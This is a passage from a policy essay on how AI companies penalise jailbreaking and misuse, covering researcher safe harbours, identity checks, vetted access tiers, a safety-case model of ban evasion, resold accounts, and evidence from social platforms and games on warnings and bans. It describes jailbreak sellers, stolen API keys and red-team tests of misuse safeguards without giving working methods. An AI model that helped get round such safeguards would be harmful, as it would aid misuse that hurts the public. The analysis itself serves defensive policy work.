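- **Disclosure:** Did she report what she found promptly and keep the details private for the agreed period?
- **Sale:** Did she refrain from selling the method or the access it gave, and from demanding money for her silence?
- **Output:** Did she keep only what she needed to prove the flaw, and delete or secure anything dangerous?

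The duty to report does the most to separate sellers from good-faith researchers, because it costs a seller much more. Suppose a jailbreak earns him $50 a day and would last 90 days if he kept it secret, earning $4,500. If he reports it on the first day and the company fixes it within a week, he earns at most $350. The researcher loses nothing by reporting, since a confirmed flaw is the result she wanted. The seller could report an old jailbreak as cover and keep a better one for his customers, so the company would have to compare the reports with the requests it has logged.

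Judging people by their conduct takes time. A court can wait to see whether someone reported a flaw, but a company that spots a run of suspicious requests has to decide what to do that day. This makes the technical safe harbour harder to design than the legal one. In the version that Longpre and colleagues sketch, researchers register their plans in advance, giving their names, institutions, topics and timetable. When the company flags an account, it looks for a matching registration and can suspend the account if it finds none. Otherwise, it checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who answers in about 30 days.

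That procedure makes credentials matter again. The artist whom Midjourney suspended would probably fail it because he had no institutional affiliation. So would many of the hobbyists who posted the first ChatGPT jailbreaks and helped developers find weaknesses. A malicious graduate student with a university email address would pass the first check. Affiliation is useful mainly because it gives the company someone to contact, and a university can discipline its own staff.

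Pre-approval also lets a company choose its critics, even without openly rejecting any, because it can leave their applications unanswered. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing OpenAI employees seemed to help applicants get into its programmes, and that outsiders sometimes heard nothing back. The proposed remedy is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, much as the University of Michigan has acted as intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Each organisation would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. But Longpre and colleagues admit that companies could pick a short list of friendly partners. A university liable for misuse might also turn down the riskiest projects, including some of the most needed.

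A company could instead require researchers to register their plans before they start, without requiring approval. It would then have a dated record to check if it later flagged a researcher's account. Researchers without an institution could register too. Registration would entitle a researcher to a human review before a suspension, unless the danger was immediate, but it would not excuse breaches of the conduct rules.

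Notifying the company is not enough when a single answer could do great harm. A person who extracts usable instructions for a biological weapon still has them after reporting it. For such requests, a company has good reason to require approval in advance, even though it will lose some independent research. The case for this is stronger if someone outside the company decides who is approved. Requests for horror stories, biased answers or details of long-fixed software flaws do not justify the same requirement.

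The doctoral student is a borderline case even under the rules her supporters propose. She belongs to a university but didn't register her project, so a company following the paper's procedure could suspend her. She reported her findings a month before publishing, rather than the usual 90 days. She also released a working tool, although the jailbreaks in it were already known. A company that judged her conduct could ask her to register her next project and agree on a publication date, and leave her account open in the meantime.

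## The case for identity checks and tiers of access

A company can loosen its safeguards for the doctoral student at less risk if it knows who she is, and it can keep the seller out only if it recognises him when he returns. Supporters of identity checks argue that a ban does little if the banned user can easily open another account, so they think companies should worry less about penalties and more about who gets an account.

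### The price of a replacement account

Suppose someone's campaign of abuse triggers N flags from the company's monitoring before he has what he wants. Each account survives k flags before the company closes it, and a replacement costs c. He gets through about N / k accounts, so the campaign costs him about

c × N / k

As an illustration, if N = 600, k = 20 and c = $5, he needs 30 accounts and pays $150. If an identity check raises the price of an account to $100, the same campaign costs $3,000.

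Every extra warning raises k. If one more warning lets each account survive 30 flags, he needs only 20 accounts and his costs fall by a third. A company could instead ban at the first flag. He would then need 600 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $3,000, the same as he pays with the identity check and 20 flags per account. But honest customers like the nurse would lose their accounts as soon as a classifier wrongly flagged them, while the identity check would take them a few minutes and require them to give up some privacy.

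The formula is crude, because it assumes that every account has the same price and that accounts are closed one at a time. Under a rule of one account per person, an attacker can open the first with his own passport but needs somebody else's for the second. A company that spots a shared payment card can close all 30 accounts together. A better jailbreak also triggers fewer flags, so someone skilled enough to finish with 40 flags needs only two accounts, which will not stop him even at $100 each.

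A few documented cases show banned AI users coming back. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist who was investigating it, so he evidently found ways to return. The company raised c by blocking his payment cards and email addresses, without checking his identity. When Microsoft cancelled the first stolen key in the Storm-2139 case, more keys soon appeared. These cases do not show how often banned users return. Social platforms and game companies have dealt with ban evasion for much longer, and some games ban the player's computer as well as the account.

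### From a ban to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The amateur is assumed to have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The $150 campaign would take at least 0.5% of that budget, and the $3,000 campaign at least 10%. The more expensive accounts would stop someone with less than $3,000, but not someone who has close to $30,000 and is willing to spend it all.

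The imaginary company checks identities so that a banned person has trouble opening a new account and probably attracts suspicion when they try. It temporarily suspends anyone who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then warns them and finally bans them if they continue. In the worst cases, a member of staff reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

To measure how much account bans hinder misuse, the company hires a red team to get answers to a set of dangerous requests. Repeatedly closing the testers' accounts would waste their time and make the results erratic, so the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a delay to their recorded time. A second red team works out how long the delay should be by trying to get past the identity check. Its members cannot legally use stolen passports, so experts estimate how much such methods would help a criminal.

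The two tests together give E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests answered. Let Q be the number of dangerous requests he would make per day if the model had no safeguards, p₀(t) his chance of success after t days with that unprotected model, and p₁(t) his chance with the safeguards on. Then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

In words, r answers take him just as far as before, but he gets them later. The yearly risk is

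a × D × ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they give up. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant leaves the assistant's own contribution.

This model also applies to the replacement accounts from the earlier example, with c measured in days instead of dollars. Suppose a project would take 60 days with an unprotected model, and each of the 30 accounts takes a day to replace. The project now takes 90 days, ignoring any time spent finding jailbreaks. Suppose also that ten people try each year, that 40% of them would persist for 60 days but only 25% for 90, and that one in ten of those who persist succeeds. The expected number of successes falls from 0.4 to 0.25 a year. If a stricter identity check made each account take three days to replace, the project would take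 150 days. If only 10% would persist that long, the expected number would fall to 0.1 a year.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a company can set each one so that it overstates the risk:

- An attacker needs at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
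- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The fourth assumption matters most for identity checks. Someone who has shown a passport may hold back for fear of arrest, and the model does not count this deterrent effect. But an attacker with money can buy an account in minutes, in which case a delay measured in days overstates how much the check slows him down. The third assumption fails if attackers share jailbreaks or accounts.

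The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its method suits harms that take many requests over days or weeks, because a person who needs only one answer never needs a second account. The company in the model is also imaginary, so the paper explains how a real company could measure the value of its bans but provides no evidence that bans work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

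OpenAI began checking the organisations that use its API in April 2025. A government ID could be used to verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), and verified organisations gained access to more advanced models. An analyst objected in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that the check covered organisations but not their individual users. OpenAI could use it to identify who ran an app, but not which of the app's users was misusing the app.

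OpenAI's current rules are stricter on repeat attempts. *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may have their access blocked. Depending on the product, OpenAI asks for a physical ID and perhaps a selfie, or business records it can compare with official registers, or both. Anyone who fails verification keeps the access they already had.

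Both companies have separate cybersecurity programmes that loosen safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak.

| Programme and tier | What the company checks | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | For individuals: age, ID, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
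| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only, with separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general ones |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | ID or business registration, and a description of the security work | Malware analysis, incident response and the checking of software flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only: proof of professional testing work, background checks and controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people |
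| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The same security controls and more, plus authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people |

The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%. A stolen Blue account would therefore have helped little with the most dangerous work in that test.

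Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also doesn't change the safeguards on biology, which Anthropic handles through a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets vetted researchers use Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, so the vetting largely determines which safeguards a customer gets. The difference can be large. In August 2026, the Fable models blocked professional biology queries altogether, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic was then still setting up its life-sciences access with the US government and had only just enrolled the first participants.

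Tiers also give a company a penalty between a warning and a ban, because it can withdraw the extra access and leave the ordinary account alone. OpenAI already does this to individual members who stop meeting its security requirements. People with vetted access have more to lose than a $20 subscription, and they can't regain that access by signing up again under a new email address. Tiers would also mean that some people no longer need a jailbreak. A penetration tester whose requests keep failing can apply for a tier that permits them, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.

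The doctoral student could apply to Anthropic as an individual researcher, but the programme covers using the model for security work, and the usage policy still applies in full. She would need prior authorisation to test the model's own safeguards.

### Privacy

An identity check links everything a customer types to a name, but it also creates a store of passport and face data. When Anthropic began its checks in April 2026, some users worried about what would happen to their data, TechRadar reported in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. A year earlier, in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer had predicted that biometric data collected for OpenAI would end up for sale when a verification partner went bankrupt or got hacked.

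According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor, Persona, collects and holds the customer's ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but keeps no copies and does not train models on them. These promises limit misuse by Anthropic, but they cannot rule out a breach at Persona, which would be harder to remedy than a leaked password because customers cannot change their faces.

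A better reply is to ask for identification only where the danger justifies it. Both companies mostly do this by tying verification to particular capabilities, although Anthropic may also ask for it during routine integrity checks. The hobbyist can then keep writing horror stories without identifying himself. But this gives up much of what supporters wanted from identity checks. If an ordinary account requires only an email address, c stays low for anyone who can do damage with such an account, including a seller with a good jailbreak.

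A company could postpone the intrusion on privacy by requiring identity checks only from banned customers who want to return. That would suit a hobbyist, but someone selling circumvention tools would ignore the offer and open a new account, unless the company could recognise him.

### People without the right documents

Anthropic accepts physical government IDs from most countries. It refuses digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, so someone whose passport is at an embassy may have no acceptable ID. OpenAI requires an ID from a country it supports, and does not offer Daybreak in every region or to anyone under 18. Individuals also need to buy a security key. These requirements are unrelated to whether a person is dangerous, and a well-funded criminal in a supported country will find it easier to comply than an honest researcher in an unsupported one.

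Passing the check may not be enough either. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer complained that OpenAI had confirmed his ID but refused him access, and would neither explain why nor let him try again. This is one person's account, but it fits the written policy. OpenAI does not override verification results by hand, and it tells applicants that "additional details about a specific decision are not available". It also removed access from some Daybreak Blue members because of a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

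Supporters can reply that a failed check leaves people with the ordinary service, which is much milder than a ban. That is a fair point for hobbyists but a weaker one for a biologist whose professional questions the ordinary model declines. Who gets excluded also depends partly on which kinds of proof a company accepts. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without the usual accreditations qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. A similar alternative for individuals, such as a reference from an employer or an open-source project, would help people whose only problem is a missing document.

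### Stolen identities

An identity check might not have stopped the users of Storm-2139, because they used the keys of customers who could all have passed it. Checking identity when an account is opened doesn't prevent someone else from using the account later.

Companies have reasonable technical defenses against stolen credentials. OpenAI requires a physical key, which stores a secret that is much harder to copy or capture with a fake login page than a password, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing individual members of Daybreak have until 1 October 2026 to adopt one. Anthropic's Defense Access permits only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will permit no long-lived keys. A key exposed on a public website, as in the Storm-2139 case, would soon stop working.

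These measures protect an honest customer from a thief. They do less to stop someone who enrols under a stolen identity and registers his own physical key. A live selfie makes that harder, but Clymer and colleagues had to rely on expert judgement to estimate how hard it would be for a determined criminal.

### Accounts for sale

An attacker who does not want to open accounts can buy access from someone who opens them. Okta, a company that sells login and sign-up security, investigated this market in July 2026 and found more than half a dozen services advertising on underground forums and messaging platforms, typically at 70% to 90% below the official price. Okta profits when companies worry about fake sign-ups, but it examined two of the services directly. One, called Poison Claude, had accidentally exposed its user count of 881, including 872 active users. The other had fewer than 1,000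 users. The Chinese-language market appears to be much larger, and Okta's account of it relies partly on an investigation by the blog ChinaTalk.

Most of these customers probably just want cheap access, or access from a country the AI companies do not serve. But the same services would also suit someone who wants to get around safeguards, because they take cryptocurrency, often ask for no personal details and may hide the customer's real IP address from the AI company.

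Poison Claude's operators told customers that they bought accounts carrying free introductory credit, pooled them and sold the usage at 5% to 15% of the official price. If an account costs $5 and comes with $100 of credit that the reseller can sell for $10, he has made a profit before the company bans it, so c in the cost formula is effectively negative. Pooling also spreads the cost of a ban. If a replacement cost $100, each of Poison Claude's active customers would have to pay about 11 cents, and most would never learn that an account had closed. A company worried about ban evasion might start by withholding free credit from people it has not verified, which would avoid requiring a passport check from everyone.

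If prices in such markets were reliable, they could replace some of the guesswork in a safety case. Okta found one seller offering a ready-made account with an AI video service for $40, but the offer was a scam, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers. Buyers who use a relay also run the risk that its operator, who can read every prompt, will sell what he reads or secretly substitute a weaker model. Someone seeking help with a weapon would have to trust the operator with the whole plan.

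Access to the vetted tiers is harder to resell. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from sharing it with outsiders and ties each approval to a particular organisation, project and model, and to a particular person or service. Anthropic caps the number of seats in its two upper tiers and requires company-controlled devices for both. A dishonest employee could still run requests for a friend, but could hardly serve 900 strangers without somebody noticing the traffic.

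For ordinary accounts, an identity check affects a seller mostly by raising his costs, and it may not raise them enough. The seller in the earlier example earned $50 a day from each account and had seven days' notice before losing it. If a replacement under a borrowed identity cost him $100, he would still make $250 per account. If the company closed each account after one day, he would lose $50 on each.

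## Whether warnings and bans change behaviour on social platforms

Making replacement accounts expensive affects only people who try to come back. Many others, such as hobbyists, might stop after a warning or a short suspension. Social platforms have tested whether these measures work, in some cases on hundreds of thousands of people.

### A stranger's warning on Twitter

In the summer of 2020, researchers at New York University warned Twitter users that hateful language could get their accounts suspended (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021, *Short of Suspension*). They first looked for accounts that Twitter was likely to suspend and saved their lists of followers. After Twitter suspended some of these accounts, the researchers picked out 4,327 of their followers who used a hateful term in at least 3% of their tweets. They randomly assigned each follower to receive one of six public messages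 or none. Each message said that an account the person followed had been suspended and warned that the same could happen to them.

Before the experiment, about 7% of these users' tweets were hateful. A warning lowered the share by 0.7 percentage points over the next week, a fall of about a tenth. The researchers found no effect over four weeks. They sent each person only one message, so repeated warnings might have worked for longer.

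The messages stressed what users would lose if suspended, the credibility of the threat or the legitimacy of the sender. Hateful language fell by 15% to 20% after the most polite message, which told people that "you have every right to express yourself" before warning them, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). But the differences between the wordings were small enough to be due to chance. Messages about what users would lose seemed to have the least effect, which fits poorly with Becker's model, in which offenders weigh penalties. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language instead of frightening them.

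The researchers counted words from a fixed list, so a user who switched to insults not on the list would seem to have improved. The warnings also came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers. An official warning might work better, or it might provoke a backlash that a stranger's message did not.

### Why most people stop after one strike

In 2023, Meta changed Facebook's penalties so that account restrictions typically begin at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations. The most serious violations, such as child exploitation, still have immediate consequences. Bickert (2023), in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, and concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. She also wrote that the old 30-day blocks had made patterns of violations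 harder to spot and had sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer.

Similarly, more than 80% of YouTube creators who receive a warning never violate the platform's policies again, according to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*. In 2019, shortly before it introduced these warnings, YouTube already reported that 94% of creators with a first strike never got a second, according to MarTech's *YouTube updates ‘strikes system’ to warn creators first*. Most creators who received a strike were therefore stopping before the warnings existed. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that warnings made creators behave worse.

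The difficulty is selection. Many people who get a strike made a mistake or a bad joke and never meant to do it again. Let s be the share of people who would have stopped anyway, and w the share of the others whom the warning stops. The share who stop is then

s + (1 − s) × w

Meta's figure that 80% of people stopped after a warning does not show how many stopped because of it. If 80% would have stopped anyway, the warning had no effect. If only 50% would have stopped anyway, the warning stopped 60% of the rest. Only a comparison with similar people who got no warning could distinguish these cases. The figure also depends on how much reoffending Meta detected. If Meta caught only half of those who reoffended, the true reoffending rate would be 40% instead of 20%.

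The same problem affects the training courses that both companies offer. Facebook and Instagram users can erase a first strike by completing a short exercise about the rule they broke, unless the violation was severe. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), over 7.1 million eligible Facebook users looked at the notice in about three months, 2.6 million started the exercise and 2.1 million finished it. Nearly half of survey respondents said they had not known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. Meta has also said that people who removed their strike became less likely to break the same policy again, but it did not say by how much, and people who volunteer for a course were probably more willing to follow the rules in the first place.

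YouTube's training makes the warning that comes before a strike expire after 90 days, rather than directly replacing a strike. Creators who later break a different policy get another warning, though YouTube's *Strikes FAQ* says the company may bar repeat offenders from further courses. This is a sensible precaution, since creators could otherwise use the courses to keep a clean record while breaking one rule after another.

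### Users just above and below the threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) avoids much of the selection problem by comparing people whose Facebook comments scored just above and just below a threshold for deletion. Facebook runs a classifier that scores comments for violence and incitement. It deletes comments that pass the threshold and warns the people who wrote them. Comments just below the threshold are nearly identical but usually stay up with reduced visibility. The study used 412 million comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022.

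Among people with no recent violation, deletion and a warning led to about 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments per person over the next week. People just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so the sanction roughly halved later violations. The effect lasted for the full 28 days of the study. People also commented less at first, but that effect wore off, which suggests they came back and behaved better.

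People with one recent violation were also blocked from posting for a day. They had about 0.28 fewer hidden or deleted comments over 28 days, though the margin of error was wide (0.07 to 0.48). First-time offenders had 0.19 fewer. This is some evidence against the idea that sanctions work only on first offenders, although one earlier violation does not make someone a committed offender.

The study's findings apply to borderline comments, and it cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion. Facebook's automated systems also count many of the violations, so some of the apparent reform may be users evading detection, as in the Reddit studies of explanations.

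Hiding a comment without deleting it had no detectable effect on its author. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. Filtering offensive content changed how visible it was but not what users did. Measures that users aren't told about can still protect other people, but an AI company that wants a customer to change his behaviour should probably tell him when it applies stricter filters to his account.

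### Longer suspensions on Roblox

Roblox, an online platform where people play and build games, has tested suspensions of different lengths. In two experiments over 26 days in 2024, it randomly assigned rule-breakers to a shorter or a longer suspension (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, 2025). The experiments excluded users under 13 and extremely serious violations.

| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
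|---|---|---|
| Users | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Suspensions compared | 1 hour and 1 day | 1 day and 3 days |
| Reoffended after the shorter one | 27.0% | 47.2% |
| Reoffended after the longer one | 25.2% | 43.4% |
| Relative reduction two weeks after the suspension began | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Relative reduction after three weeks | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The results give the strict view some support. Longer suspensions reduced reoffending in both experiments and had no significant effect on the total time people spent on Roblox. But the gain was small, with about 18 fewer reoffenders per 1,000 people with a first violation.

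Some of the drop in reoffending may come from the time players spent locked out rather than from a change in their behaviour. The researchers counted offences from the start of the suspension, so a player locked out for an extra day had less time to reoffend. Even a player who returned and behaved as before would have a slightly lower total after three weeks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the day of suspension out of their count.

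Some players also kept playing while suspended, probably by switching to other accounts. If the longer suspension had kept everyone out, nobody in that group could have reoffended during the extra time, but reoffending fell by only 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second.

The difference between the columns supports Stigler's argument for going easy on first offenders, because people on their second violation in a month were much more likely to offend again. However, Roblox did not test permanent bans or warnings without a suspension, so the experiments do not show whether either would have worked better.

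Evidence from Wikipedia is less favourable to long suspensions. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found no significant difference in reoffending between editors blocked for more than a day and those blocked for a day or less. But 30% of those with the longer blocks quit within a month, compared with 24% of the others. Administrators did not assign the blocks at random. If they gave longer blocks to worse offenders, those blocks could have reduced reoffending even though the two groups reoffended at similar rates.

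A first ban can also annoy people. *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (Mitch Daniels School of Management, 2026) describes a study of 34,258 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, who posted about 12.7 more answers than expected in the six weeks after their first temporary ban. The answers were shorter, more negative and less logical, though not necessarily against the rules. Users whose work Zhihu had recognised with badges or highlights instead posted less and wrote better answers. AI companies have no obvious equivalent of a badge for hobbyists, but vetted testers with extra access might respond as the recognised Zhihu users did.

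### Committed offenders and automated accounts

Averages are of limited use to an AI company because they mostly reflect casual offenders. Gleason and colleagues also grouped Roblox users by the number of earlier violations in their whole history on the platform. In the first experiment, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among users with none, 9.0% among those with one to four, and 4.4% among those with five or more.

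These are relative reductions, which can mislead when one group reoffends more than another. Suppose that 15% of first-time offenders and 43% of frequent offenders would reoffend after the shorter suspension. The longer one would then stop about 19 in every 1,000 users from reoffending in both groups. More than 400 in every 1,000 frequent offenders would still reoffend, so a company could reasonably use longer suspensions while expecting them to have little effect on its most persistent offenders.

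*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* found that the most involved Wikipedia editors were less likely to leave during a block but more likely to reoffend soon after it. On Twitter, *I'll be back* (2021) found that restored accounts had a similar tone before and after suspension. Some of those suspensions may have been mistakes, in which case the users had nothing to correct.

An experiment on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people chat through avatars, is especially relevant because it covered private messages. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, used a model to predict who would break the rules on sexual grooming or become a target. Over 138 days, the app sent warnings to 12,842 high-risk players, while 12,844 similar players got none. The message repeated three rules and said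 the player's behaviour resembled that of people who had been in trouble.

The warnings reduced violations among women for 12 weeks but had only a limited effect on men, whose predicted risk was higher. The experiment cannot show that warnings fail with the most dangerous people, because the app sent the same message to potential offenders and potential victims, and a child who sends a photo under pressure counts as a violator too. The researchers also inferred each player's sex from the avatar.

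The closest match to people who use circumvention tools is the scrapers Meta acts against, automated accounts that collect other users' data. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, added a warning to the responses Instagram could use against suspected scrapers. A warned account could make no more web requests until it acknowledged the message. In a two-week test with about 804,000 accounts in each group, adding this option reduced scraping by 15%.

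A month later, some scrapers had found a way around the warning and resumed scraping almost immediately. Meta's system, which learns from the results of earlier responses, cut its use of the warning from 13% of cases to 4%. Total scraping still fell by 24% over that month, but this before-and-after comparison had no control group. The warning also impeded software that could not click a button, so fear of punishment may explain little of the original 15%.

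A second experiment bears more directly on the choice between strict and graded enforcement. Instagram's old rule disabled an account if its score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. The new system could choose among responses such as a warning, a puzzle to prove the user was human, a code sent by text message and a temporary lockout. It reduced scraping by 59% compared with the old rule, without reducing the number of days people used Instagram. On Facebook, where the old rules were more sophisticated, it reduced scraping by 4.5%.

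The Instagram result is good evidence for having more than one penalty, but it doesn't show that a warning works better than a lockout on the same account. The old rule took no action against suspicious accounts below its threshold, but the new system could. The new system also chose each response based on the account's predicted behaviour, whereas a published ladder of penalties would start everyone at the same step.

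### Removing communities and influential people

In 2015, Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including one for mocking fat people and one for racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared members of these two communities with similar Reddit users before and after the ban. More of the members' accounts than expected went inactive. Members who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the communities they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

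That effect is far larger than any in the warning experiments, but the researchers measured something different. They tracked words distinctive of the banned communities, and some of that slang would probably have faded once its users had nowhere to share it. The 80% also leaves out everyone who quit, some of whom may have taken their hate speech to other sites. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) adds that most studies of Reddit bans covered only one or two notorious communities and reported average changes, which hide differences between users.

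Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in 2020, with mixed results. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that 15.6% of their core users left Reddit and that those who left had been the most toxic group. The median toxicity of those who stayed fell, but a minority became much more toxic, which the study attributes to resentment. According to Gleason and colleagues' summary, 6.6% of the remaining users became less toxic and 5% became more so. The lower median would matter less if the 5% included the people most capable of doing harm.

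Removing individuals can also change how their supporters behave. Gleason and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Shagun Jhaver and three others, who found that when Twitter removed influential accounts, people talked about them less and their supporters became less active and less toxic. Like members of Reddit's banned communities, the supporters had lost something they gathered around. The closest equivalent for AI is shutting down a forum where people trade jailbreaks or removing a well-known provider from it. Closing one customer's chatbot account has no comparable effect on other people.

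### How much carries over to AI accounts

Of these findings, those on casual offenders probably apply best to people who bypass AI safety filters. Many people who break rules online don't know the rule or don't expect anyone to enforce it, and a message can correct either mistake. Hobbyists may think their chats are private, so a notice that the company has seen their activity could surprise them more than it would surprise people who post in public. Pigg Party's results suggest that such notices can change how some people behave in private messages.

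Other parts of the evidence depend on connections between users. Yildirim and colleagues sent warnings that mentioned a suspended user whom the recipient followed, and they doubted that news of a stranger's suspension would work as well. AI customers usually don't know anyone the company has banned. They also have no followers to lose, so a banned customer mainly loses a subscription and saved work, and has the trouble of switching to a rival. The large changes after Reddit closed whole communities are therefore a poor guide to the effects of banning an AI account.

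Sellers of these tools stop when the business is no longer profitable. They resemble a scraper that resumes as soon as it gets past a warning more than a Facebook user who posts an angry comment.

None of these experiments weakens the case for skipping the warning when someone seeks help with a biological weapon. Roblox excluded its most serious violations, and Meta and YouTube were mostly dealing with conduct that would do limited harm if repeated. A 10% reduction in hateful tweets is useful because each one does a little harm, but the same reduction would be far too small for requests where a single answer could be enough to help someone build a weapon.

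For ordinary jailbreaking, the evidence favours a warning followed by short suspensions. Facebook's results suggest that a prompt, visible sanction can change behaviour, and Roblox's results suggest that a longer sanction has only a little more effect. But even a very high success rate among hobbyists would be almost no evidence of how sellers would respond.

### A test that AI companies could run now

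An AI company that warns customers whose scores pass a threshold could use its existing records to compare those just above the threshold with those just below it, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did. This would give a first estimate of whether the warnings change behaviour.

It could then randomly assign what customers see after a first minor violation:

- no message beyond the ordinary refusal
- a short notice that names the rule
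- the same notice with the penalty for a repeat offence
- the same notice with advice on how to get legitimate help, such as with violent fiction

The filters would keep working for everyone, so customers who got no message would be no more dangerous than they are now. Comparing the second and third messages would show whether the threat has any effect beyond that of the explanation. The company should exclude requests that could cause severe harm from the experiment. It should also assign messages by person instead of by account, as Roblox did, so that someone with several accounts does not receive different messages.

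If 20% of customers reoffend within 60 days of an ordinary refusal, the company would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. A company that bans millions of accounts a year, as Anthropic does, should easily find that many.

The main measure would be the share of people who try to bypass a safeguard again within 30, 60 and 90 days. The company should also record cancelled subscriptions and new accounts linked to the same person, since someone who leaves or returns under another name may not have changed their behaviour. Staff who do not know which message a customer received could check a random sample of conversations for violations that the classifiers missed. The company should publish separate results for people with no earlier violations, those with several, and those it suspects of selling access, even if the last group is too small for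 a precise estimate.

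## What game companies learned from banning cheaters

Online games offer far more evidence about sellers than social platforms do. In a multiplayer shooter such as Counter-Strike or Call of Duty, a cheat is software that gives a player an unfair advantage, such as by aiming his gun or showing him opponents behind walls. Builders write the cheats, websites sell them by subscription, and players run them against strangers. Game companies have banned those players for more than twenty years and have also sued the sellers.

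Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites advertise openly, often take credit cards, and usually have a status page showing which cheats currently work. A month's subscription costs between $10 and $240. From the sites' traffic, they estimated that 30,000 to 174,000 people a month buy cheats there, spending $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The range is wide because they had to assume that 0.7% to 4% of visitors buy something, as in ordinary online shops. They were able to check their estimate for one seller, Veteran Cheats, against payment records from a lawsuit. It had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, more than their highest estimate of 3,699, so the real market may be larger.

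### Permanent bans and banned computers

Valve owns Counter-Strike and runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Its detection system, Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), looks for known cheats on the computers of people who connect to a protected server, according to Steam Support's *Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) System*. Anyone it catches permanently loses access to that game's protected servers, even for a first offence. Valve accepts no appeals, even from customers who say somebody else was using their account, according to Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*. Valve won't name the cheat it found because that "would only benefit cheat developers".

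A cheat maker who gets a VAC ban therefore learns that Valve detected something, but not what. Valve issues separate bans in Counter-Strike 2 for cheating, automated play and manipulating ranks, without giving a reason, according to Steam Support's *CS2*. A player may not know which of these rules he broke.

The policy is strict but narrow. A banned player keeps the rest of his games, and Valve's Steamworks documentation instructs developers not to exclude players for cheating in another developer's game. The main penalty is that he cannot move his games or items to a new account. If he wants to return to a game that costs $40, he has to pay $40 again, which gives Valve some of the benefit of an identity check without asking for identification.

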